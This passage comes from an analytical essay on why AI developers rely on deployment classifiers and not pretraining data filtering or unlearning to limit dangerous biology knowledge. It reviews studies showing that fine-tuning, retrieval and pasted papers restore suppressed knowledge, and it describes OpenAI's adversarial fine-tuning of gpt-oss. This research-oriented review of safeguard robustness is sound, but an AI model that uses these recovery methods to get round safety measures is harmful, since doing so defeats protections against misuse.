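This is weaker evidence against removal than it sounds. Halving a collection of biology texts is very different from removing the dangerous ones, because a model can often learn a fact from half as many documents. The researchers also don't say whether OpenAI had applied its CBRN filters to o4-mini. If it had, the comparison can't measure the effect of those filters. Kyle O'Brien (2026), who has led research on filtering, finds OpenAI's negative result hard to reconcile with Anthropic's positive one. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic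 removed documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, while OpenAI's comparison mainly tested the effect of less biology text overall.

The paper came out in August 2025, after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The researchers may have known the result earlier, but OpenAI has never said that it influenced the safeguards on any closed model.

### The results arrive after the training

A simpler possible explanation, which none of the companies has stressed, is that by the time a developer has good evidence that a model is dangerous, it is too late to filter the training data. Before each deployment, OpenAI compiles its test results into a report for an internal group of leaders, who decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. By then pretraining is over. If they decide it has, the company can still add classifiers, monitoring or access controls, or attempt unlearning, but it would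 have to repeat pretraining to filter the data.

Developers do get some warning. OpenAI tests its models during training, and Anthropic began preparing for ASL-3 after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a few months' warning is much more useful for building classifiers than for filtering pretraining data. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the programme to Opus 4. This let it improve the classifiers before Opus 4 was ready. A filter can also be developed in advance, but it protects a model only if the developer uses it before pretraining begins.

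Newer training methods probably make it harder to decide whether to filter a model's training data. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training" as before, and that it was releasing better models more often as a result. If a model becomes dangerous late in training, the developer has to make the filtering decision well before it can know how capable the finished model will be.

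Classifiers also suit a company that is unsure whether it needs them, as Anthropic was with Opus 4. A classifier is easy to switch off, whereas a developer that had filtered out too much knowledge would need to train the model further to restore it.

Timing can at most help to explain the choices developers made in 2025. OpenAI had CBRN filters in 2024, so it could act before pretraining when it wanted to. Timing also doesn't explain the lack of interest in unlearning, which developers do after pretraining. In February 2026, Anthropic still relied on classifiers for Claude Opus 4.6, after about nine months since the Opus 4 launch in which it could have changed course.

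### What the policies ask for

The companies' own rules also favoured classifiers. For ASL-3, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria, and its launch report listed what it had done to meet each one. Several criteria apply after launch. The company must monitor how well its defences are working, repair breaches quickly and decide how to give trusted users different access. Anthropic planned to reinforce its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Nobody can repair a data filter that quickly or lift it for one customer.

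A developer that relied on filtering alone would therefore fail this standard, even with a fairly good filter. The standard wouldn't apply if the filter worked so well that the model clearly fell below the threshold. But under Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases, if the filter only made it uncertain whether a dangerous model still crossed the threshold, the company would have to do all the same work. This gives a team with limited time a strong incentive to put its effort into classifiers.

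OpenAI's framework is less restrictive. It counts removal among the possible safeguards, and OpenAI wants every safeguard to have a measure of how well it works and a minimum level it must reach. Filtering could pass such a test, but OpenAI could find out only after training the model.

The wording of the policies is public, but we can only guess whether it influenced the decision. The companies wrote the policies themselves, and Anthropic may have written its standard to fit the method it already expected to use.

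### Competition and secrecy

Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing how they pretrain their models because they want to protect themselves from competitors and worry about copyright claims (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, Fortune). In her view, they have the resources for filtering: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

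Biderman's explanation accounts better for the developers' silence than for their choice of classifiers. If she is right, a company might be filtering its data without saying so. She also has a stake in this, because her lab had just published research in favour of filtering.

Secrecy about training data could still have affected which safeguards the companies chose to rely on. A developer that cited data filtering to justify a release would have to show someone what it had removed and what was left, but it can explain a classifier without showing anyone the model's training data. Anthropic has published a good deal about how it builds its classifiers and almost nothing about how it filters its data. This fits the explanation, but no company has confirmed it.

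There is better evidence that OpenAI considers its rivals when it sets safeguards. Its framework says it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. The clause doesn't mention classifiers, but a company can relax a classifier much faster than it can restore knowledge filtered out of a model's training data.

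A model that is bad at biology is also harder to sell to drug companies and universities. Wei writes that broad filtering would make models "much less useful for science" and presents this as a loss to the public, but it would also be a loss to Anthropic's business. Nothing the company has published lets readers separate the two motives.

### What gpt-oss reveals about the choice

OpenAI's open-weight models can help test some of these explanations, because the company couldn't rely on classifiers to guard them. If OpenAI thought removing the knowledge was worthless, it would have had no reason to do it for these models. If it preferred classifiers mainly for convenience, it should have done more removal on these models than on those that classifiers could guard.

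The second prediction fits better. OpenAI cut the biology data for gpt-oss in a way it had not for o4-mini, a closed model. It was evidently willing to give up some biology in training when it had fewer other protections, although it hasn't given this as its reason.

But it didn't justify the release by pointing to what it had removed. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They trained a near-final version of the larger model to stop refusing and to be as capable in biology as possible. The resulting model beat o3, a model below High, by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on a set of outside tests.

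OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group concluded the model did not reach High even after this treatment. OpenAI also checked whether the release would greatly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

OpenAI therefore used the inability argument for gpt-oss and supported it with a comparison to rival models. It didn't need to show that filtering had made the model weak, and its researchers' comparison with o4-mini suggests that cutting biology data had not done so. If a model intended for open release did reach High in tests like these, OpenAI couldn't rely on a classifier and would have to remove the capability far more thoroughly or withhold the weights.

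## Does removing the knowledge remove the capability?

Google DeepMind's researchers reported doubts that unlearning removes anything from a model's weights, and Jerry Wei of Anthropic wrote that narrow filtering did little and that tools would weaken it further. Published experiments support the doubts about unlearning much better than those about filtering. Unlearning mostly leaves the knowledge in the weights, where someone can recover it. Filtering keeps much of it out, but anyone with the right documents can put it back by training the model on them or pasting one into the conversation.

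### Unlearning mostly hides knowledge

A model can stop answering questions on a subject and still contain the answers. It doesn't store each fact in a separate place where a developer could find and delete it, so an unlearning method adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the unwanted subject and still does well on everything else. A small change that disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up can achieve this while leaving the facts in the weights. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a 2024 method that researchers often use as a baseline, works in roughly this way. It scrambles the model's internal activity on text about the unwanted subject and tries to preserve that activity on other text.

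Anthropic cites two studies from 2024 on whether such methods remove anything. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If a model has truly lost the date, its weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has completely removed the fact if and only if

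I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can measure this quantity directly in a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They collected facts that give almost no clue to one another, including a set from WMDP, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining contained no information about that last fifth, so if the model answered those questions well, unlearning must have left the knowledge in the model. They tried RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. With every method, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy.

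They also warned that some tests make unlearning look more effective than it is. Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model on made-up facts and then try to remove them. These facts seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining, where a model learns most of its biology.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reached a similar conclusion by attacking a different small model. (This is Boyi Wei of Princeton, not Anthropic's Jerry Wei.) The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. After RMU it scored 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lost only one point on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, so by the usual measures the unlearning had worked. A small amount of further training brought the biology score back to 62.4%. Training on text from outside the removed subject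 restored almost as much, so the model can't have been learning the answers from scratch.

For comparison, the same original model was trained to refuse questions on these subjects. Further training undid that too, raising the score from 27.9% to 57.3%. On this evidence, unlearning was no better than ordinary refusal training at preventing recovery of the knowledge.

In both studies, the attacker had the model's weights, which users of Claude or ChatGPT don't have. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% with prompts alone, but they needed the weights to design those prompts. Unlearning may therefore resist attacks better in a closed model than these figures suggest. It would still be weak support for the inability argument, because the developer's own testers have the weights.

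Researchers have since proposed more robust methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes one that leaves a model with markedly lower accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after an attack, though it also describes current methods in general as lacking robustness. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a further stage after RMU. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this reduced how much WMDP knowledge returned, whether the later training was malicious or benign. Both methods are improvements, but their developers tested them on small models against attacks they chose themselves. RMU also resisted several attacks in its developers' tests, but some of the same kinds of attack succeeded once Łucki and colleagues adapted them.

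*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared many methods on four models. Models treated with the methods that looked best before an attack tended to regain the most accuracy after it. RMU had reduced one model's accuracy on the unwanted subject almost to chance, but the attack restored nearly 28 percentage points. Some other versions regained almost no accuracy, but only because unlearning had barely changed them. A low recovery figure can therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the method had little effect.

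### What Deep Ignorance did

Deeb and Roger dismissed filtering as impractical in 2024 because pretraining datasets are so large. Less than a year later, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported filtering a dataset of more than 400 million documents and training several models on what was left. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the University of Oxford, were mainly interested in open-weight models.

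Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, which another language model compiled from 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had gathered as examples of worrying biology. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms, and the filter passes them with almost no computation. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. This stage is needed because words such as "pathogen" also appear in harmless text, such as advice about covering your cough.

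The classifier had learned mostly from scientific papers, and the researchers worried that it would miss the same information in other formats. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added these to the classifier's training examples.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The last 50 billion came from a final phase with more high-quality and specialist text. All the models had the same design and amount of training, so differences between them should come from the data.

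The "strong filter" removed every document flagged by the blocklist, which was 8.42% of the main dataset and 9.36% of the final phase. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier classified as safe, and so removed only 4.96%. To keep the amount of science about the same, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had classified as safe.

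The researchers also had to fix the test, because someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
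|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

When the model rated each answer separately, filtering reduced its score to roughly the level of guessing. In the multiple-choice version, the weak filter halved the model's lead over guessing, while Anthropic's researchers reported a cut of one third in their own filtering experiment. The remaining nine-point lead could come from biology that the filter missed, or from multiple-choice test-taking tricks that still worked after the repairs. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that such tricks explained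 some of their other multiple-choice results.

Filtering hardly changed the general scores. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The average of the four general tests rose with the weak filter, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, so it doesn't show that filtering makes models more capable.

Filtering also required little computing. Building and running the fullest version of the filter took 0.83% as much as training the model, and the weak filter took 0.61%. The whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. The computing required is therefore a weak objection for a developer that filters before it trains.

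### How hard is it to teach the knowledge back?

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The test was demanding because WMDP's creators had drawn their questions from papers in this same collection.

The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers had applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a leading technique of the time for suppressing knowledge after pretraining, disrupts a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. Before any tampering, it had worked better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but a little fine-tuning returned the model to the level of an unprotected one. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, while the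 filtered models' WMDP scores didn't change. Earlier techniques had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, describes this as resistance to tampering and doesn't claim that filtering would survive unlimited training on good data. The resistance is also less impressive in absolute terms, since the 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands.

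O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding the data. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which contain only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A dangerous collection might be much harder to assemble. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

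Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs would cost about $50, if the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model. They write as though such a run would recover everything the filter had removed, but O'Brien and colleagues found only partial recovery. Still, paying $50 to recover much of the lost knowledge isn't a serious obstacle for anyone with the papers and the weights.

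Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, on data with viral proteins removed. Later fine-tuning the models on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. These models are very different from chatbots, but they show that filtering offers little protection against someone who has the missing data ready to use.

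Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that restoring a suppressed capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. A well-filtered model meets this standard almost by definition, because it never had the capability. But teaching a new subject to a model that is already competent in language and general science can take few resources, so a developer could meet the standard with a model that is easy to retrain.

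In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to increase the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore removed knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

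At about 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone took about 100,000 tokens to retrain. Applying RMU after filtering raised this to about 150,000, and pushing the model away from medicine throughout its training raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone. In the smallest model tested, this last method required only three times as many tokens as filtering alone. If the advantage kept growing with model size, the method could make a large model quite expensive to retrain, but so far it has raised the amount of text needed from roughly 16 scientific papers' worth to a little over 300.

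These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they are not directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical writing, which it can probably learn to do better by picking up vocabulary and style. Answering WMDP's questions requires particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go further than filtering by training models on deliberately false biology, but they found no convincing benefit, and some of those models scored higher on WMDP afterwards.

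The results on model size are more encouraging for filtering, which had a stronger effect in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports on language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones in learning the excluded subject and resisted hostile fine-tuning more strongly. Maiwald and colleagues also saw a growing effect in protein models, and they mention an experiment that found the same in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. These results weaken the objection that filtering works only in toy models, though the largest of these models is still small by frontier standards.

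How much the retraining results matter depends on who holds the weights. Ordinary users of a closed model can't alter it, so the effort needed to retrain it matters mainly if somebody steals the weights or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. The developer's own staff would also use retraining to check that the knowledge is really missing.

### When the knowledge comes from outside

Filtering the training data removes documents on one subject, but the model can still follow a scientific text, draw conclusions from it and explain it to a beginner. If a removed paper appears in the conversation, the model can use it for as long as it stays there, without any change to its weights.

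O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 new questions. They took short summaries of papers from WMDP's collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the summary. In the closed-book version, which gave the models only the question, the filtered models did little better than chance. In the open-book version, which also included the summary, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

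This is good evidence that a filtered model can still use information it is given. It doesn't show how much the model could help with a long project, because the researchers supplied the right passage every time. In real work, somebody has to find the right papers, notice where they disagree, combine them and fill in the steps the papers leave out. Background knowledge helps with all of this, and a filtered model has less of it. Even with the summary in front of it, the filtered model still did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

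Agents, systems that run searches and use other tools by themselves, can do some of that finding and combining, so tests that look up one passage probably understate what a capable agent could recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes online retrieval as a limit on what any intervention during training can guarantee. It cites a 2025 study for this and adds no new measurement. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that study found that models often behave less safely once they have retrieval tools. That is a different problem from whether a filtered model can regain a missing skill.

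O'Brien and colleagues also defend filtering by arguing that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in a paper's summary, but much less so for a whole plan. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 and the internet wrote far better plans than people with only the internet, so Opus 4 evidently gave them help that a search engine couldn't.

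We can't tell from the trial where that help came from. Filtering would have removed much of the advantage if Opus 4 was mostly supplying knowledge from its training, but little of it if the model was mostly reading, organising and explaining. Running the same trial with a filtered model of similar ability would largely settle the question, but a developer would have to train one.

A company that runs its own model has some control over the search tool. It could block certain sources or, as EleutherAI suggests, give only trusted users access to databases of sensitive papers. But it can't stop a user from pasting in a paper found elsewhere.

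A deployment classifier could catch the pasted paper from outside the model, and circuit breaking can do so from inside. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models mostly failed the open-book questions, even though the text they were given contained the answer. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and open-book access together, which is discouraging for open-weight models. Users of a closed model usually can't fine-tune away the circuit breaking, so combining it with filtering might work better there.

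Wei's point about tools therefore holds up fairly well. The open-book results, published about six months before his post, also indicate that learned knowledge isn't the only source of the capability. But he was predicting how much a model could help by doing its own research, and the open-book test didn't measure that because the research had already been done.

### Could a model work it out for itself?

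Another argument against filtering is that a model could in principle rediscover the removed knowledge without outside documents, if it reasons well enough and still knows ordinary biology. Scientists discovered every existing dangerous technique by starting from more general knowledge. A weaker version of the argument is that better models are better at filling gaps in their knowledge, so each generation would lose less from the same filter.

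No published measurement shows a frontier-scale model re-deriving knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Among the small models that researchers have tested, the larger ones lose more knowledge of the excluded subject when it is filtered out. Re-derivation is therefore not an established reason to give up on filtering. But small models that answer one question at a time aren't much good at the long chains of reasoning that re-derivation would take, so they are a poor test of it.

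Larger models may partly make up for gaps in their training data, judging by results from protein models. Maiwald and colleagues compared how much filtered and unfiltered models improved at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. For viral proteins, which were excluded from the filtered models' training data, they improved 36% as much. The larger filtered models did get better at predicting mutations in viral proteins, presumably because these have something in common with other proteins, but the gap between them and the unfiltered models widened.

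A wider gap doesn't make the filtered model safe, though. Anthropic's threshold depends on how much the model helps a person, not on how much better an unfiltered version would have been. A filtered model could keep falling further behind its unfiltered version and still cross the threshold a generation after it.

The kind of knowledge that is missing also matters. Deeb and Roger built their experiment from facts that nobody could infer from the others, such as the year of an event. Many results in biology are somewhat similar, because they had to be found by experiment and a model can't work them out by reasoning alone. Other information, such as why a common procedure might fail, follows more naturally from general laboratory knowledge. A strong reasoner would probably recover this kind more easily, and it may matter a good deal to a novice who is stuck.

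O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Filtering has had mixed results with toxic language, they suggest, because a model doesn't need particular facts to be offensive. If they are right, filtering should work better against specific findings than against general competence.

To help a novice, a model would have to re-derive a method reliably, because a novice has no easy way to tell a correct derivation from a plausible mistake. Independent testers of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already noticed errors that only an expert would spot. Re-derivation could therefore work for an expert who can check the results in a laboratory but be of little use to novices, whom the 2025 thresholds mainly describe. It would become more useful to them as models made fewer mistakes.

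### What small models and multiple-choice tests can show

Small models are useful for testing cause and effect. O'Brien and colleagues could train several nearly identical models that differed only in their data, which would be extremely expensive at frontier scale. They found that removing a modest share of documents can stop a model from learning a body of facts, and that facts a model never learned are harder to bring out than facts it has learned to suppress. There's no obvious reason why either finding would reverse in a larger model.

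The size of the effect may not carry over to frontier models. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test. They were not trained to follow instructions, and they worked only with text. A filter that lowers such a model's score from 43% to 34% might have a larger or smaller effect on a model that starts near the top of the scale. Results from models of different sizes suggest the effect would be larger, but nobody can safely extrapolate from 5 billion parameters to a frontier model that also searches, reasons at length and reads images.

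The choice of test may also have favoured the filter. O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from the same collection of papers that WMDP's creators had used to write the questions, so they knew unusually well what to remove. A developer worried about real weapons has no such list and would have to decide which parts of biology are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they set this problem aside and used WMDP as their target. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls good labelling at scale a critical challenge for filtering, though it agrees that filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning does.

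WMDP tests factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say that it doesn't measure a model's ability to help with biological weapons, which may also depend on using tools and interpreting images. The open-book results also make a low score less reassuring, since a model's score can rise from near chance to near normal once it has the right page. The companies' decisions in 2025 depended on harder tests, such as Anthropic's two-day planning trial and its long virology tasks, and the *Deep Ignorance* models were never given tests of that kind.

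## How much legitimate biology is lost with the dangerous part?

Jerry Wei's main objection to filtering was that a filter broad enough to work would also remove too much legitimate science. Whether he is right depends on how much the dangerous part of biology overlaps with the rest, which researchers have studied only in small models. It also depends on how much scientists lose when a classifier blocks their questions. Most of the evidence on blocked questions comes from 2026, when users complained that Anthropic's newest public model wouldn't explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

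### Why vaccine work and weapons work overlap

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two examples of legitimate research that overlaps with dangerous biology. The plainer one is live vaccines, because scientists have to grow the same pathogen they want to prevent. The other is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash.

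Some kinds of dangerous knowledge overlap with legitimate biology more than others. A fact about one pathogen may appear in a handful of papers and matter to few people. A protocol, a written procedure for a laboratory technique, usually works on many organisms, most of them harmless. Troubleshooting, the kind of help a novice needs most, is more general still, because knowing why cultures die or samples get contaminated is useful in almost any biology laboratory.

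A filter that removes only documents about weapons leaves most troubleshooting advice in place, but one that also removes that advice takes away much of what working biologists want from a model. This may be why Anthropic's narrow filtering had so little effect, although Wei doesn't give that explanation. The problem is worst in virology, because nearly everything scientists learn about how a virus infects people helps them stop it and could also help someone spread it.

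Legitimate biology and weapons work often differ only in intention. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked some researchers over possible weapons work. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon could ask many of the same questions, and a person can split a large project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. Developers can at least apply a classifier to the question and the conversation around it, but they apply a data filter only to individual documents, months or years before anyone asks the model anything.

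How much harmless biology a filter removes depends partly on the cut-off that the developer chooses. With a lower cut-off, the filter catches more dangerous documents and also throws out more harmless ones. Recall is the share of the dangerous documents that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really were dangerous. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect filter:

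F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Even a filter that does well on a test set can remove a lot of legitimate biology, because dangerous documents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 94% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 6% of the others. Out of a million documents, it would remove 940 dangerous ones and about 60,000 harmless ones. A developer who saw these results would raise the cut-off for removal. Many of the harmless documents removed would probably be microbiology papers and laboratory manuals, and few would be on unrelated subjects such as cooking or football.

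### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen and colleagues had to deal with this trade-off in the experiment that Anthropic published in August 2025. They tried six methods of recognising CBRN text, some of them variants of one another:

- They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- They gave a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written rules on what to flag, and tried two versions of the rules.
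- They compared an ordinary model with one that had seen a lot of harmful CBRN text. If the second model found a document much easier to predict, the document was probably about CBRN.
- They trained a very cheap classifier that looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- They searched for names from a list of worrying terms and measured how densely they occurred.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. A version of the model that doesn't refuse produced the harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP. The harmless ones were the model's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules got the best F1 score on these documents, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94.

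The small model needed little enough compute to run over the whole collection, so the researchers built three filters around it. One used the small model alone, one added the search for names, and one added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. Adding the names made no consistent difference. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best method on the test documents, made the filter worse, and models trained on the result did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that harm is too subtle to define in a set of instructions.

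This is discouraging for a developer that wants to know in advance how much a filter will protect and how much legitimate biology the model will lose. Scores on test documents favored the wrong filter, and the researchers found this out only by pretraining models on the filtered data. That check would be very expensive at frontier scale.

They used only the small model, training pairs from scratch with and without filtering at several cut-offs. They tested each pair on five harmless subjects: prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. They watched chemistry and biology most closely because an overly aggressive filter lowered those scores most. At the cut-off they settled on, which produced the fall from 33.7% to 30.8% on WMDP, none of the harmless scores dropped significantly. The mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some cut-offs and falling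 at others.

The 33% reduction that the researchers report is the cut in the model's lead over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points either way. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The researchers also chose this cut-off from several, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

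The larger difficulty is that neither model could answer many of the questions without guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 33.7% therefore implies that it could answer about 12% of the questions, and a score of 30.8% about 8%. The filter removed the answers to roughly four questions in every hundred, from a model that couldn't have answered most of the others.

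A frontier model would start much higher. If it scored 85%, it could answer about 80% of the questions without guessing. Cutting its lead over guessing by a third would lower its score to 65%, and it could still answer more than half the questions without guessing. The same filter might not cut a stronger model's lead by a third.

The evidence that harmless biology survives has the same weakness. MMLU's chemistry and biology questions are at school and university level, well below the level at which a vaccine researcher needs help. A model could keep all its undergraduate biology, lose most of its research virology, and score almost the same on these questions. A weak model may not have had much research virology to lose. The same limit applies to *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering barely changed the general scores. Both experiments are good evidence that a developer can remove some weapons-related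 facts without damaging a model's basic science. They don't measure the loss to working scientists, which was Wei's concern.

### Why Anthropic's later judgment was so much harsher

Chen and colleagues concluded that filtering could make models safer "without compromising usefulness". Less than six months later, Wei wrote that filtering enough data to matter would make models much less useful for science.

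These claims can both be true, since Chen and colleagues removed only a little knowledge, while Wei was considering how much Anthropic would have to remove to make a model unhelpful with weapons. More aggressive filtering does more damage to a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, and Chen and colleagues saw the beginning of this in their results. Nobody has published how much legitimate knowledge a frontier model would lose if it were filtered enough to fall below a danger threshold. Filtering looks worthwhile if the model would lose only a few specialised topics, but Wei is right if it would lose most of molecular biology.

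One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied to Wei online, asking for details missing from Wei's post. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built the filter, whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, and whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or with agentic tasks, in which a model works through a long assignment with tools. He also asked how much neighbouring dual-use knowledge the models had lost for a given reduction in dangerous capability, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones.

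Replacing the flagged documents could make a big difference to the result. He wrote that in his own project, adding more general biology in their place undid most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer that skips this step trains its model on less biology overall and may then blame the loss on the removal of dangerous material. The question about tests could well count against filtering, though, because a model that has lost the facts may still do well on an agentic task if it can look them up.

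He concedes that crude filtering will struggle to be precise, but complains that outsiders know too little to say how precise a careful filter could be. He has a stake in the answer because he has worked on filtering. Still, these are ordinary questions to ask about an experiment, and Anthropic could probably answer most of them without revealing anything dangerous.

### Removing words instead of documents

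Part of the loss comes from discarding whole documents. An article about a water-saving greenhouse may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep or discard all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Radford (independent) tested removing only individual tokens (words and word fragments).

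The researchers' models were too small to have dangerous capabilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. Their experiment therefore directly tests how much filtering out one science damages a model's knowledge of a related one.

Rathi and Radford could not label every word in a huge collection by hand, so they used an existing open-weight model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They broke the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic. They had other AI models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, and kept about 600. A token (a word or part of a word) counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter would catch the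 whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

This was too slow for an entire pretraining collection, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It uses the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" could be a medical or a computer security term. They then applied either loss masking, which keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them, or removal, which replaces those tokens in the input with a placeholder.

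The first experiment compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, removing from 3% to 50% of all the training text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filters consistently preserved more biology. A developer could therefore keep at least some of the biology that document filtering removes by filtering tokens instead.

They also trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other sciences and in non-science subjects didn't fall noticeably.

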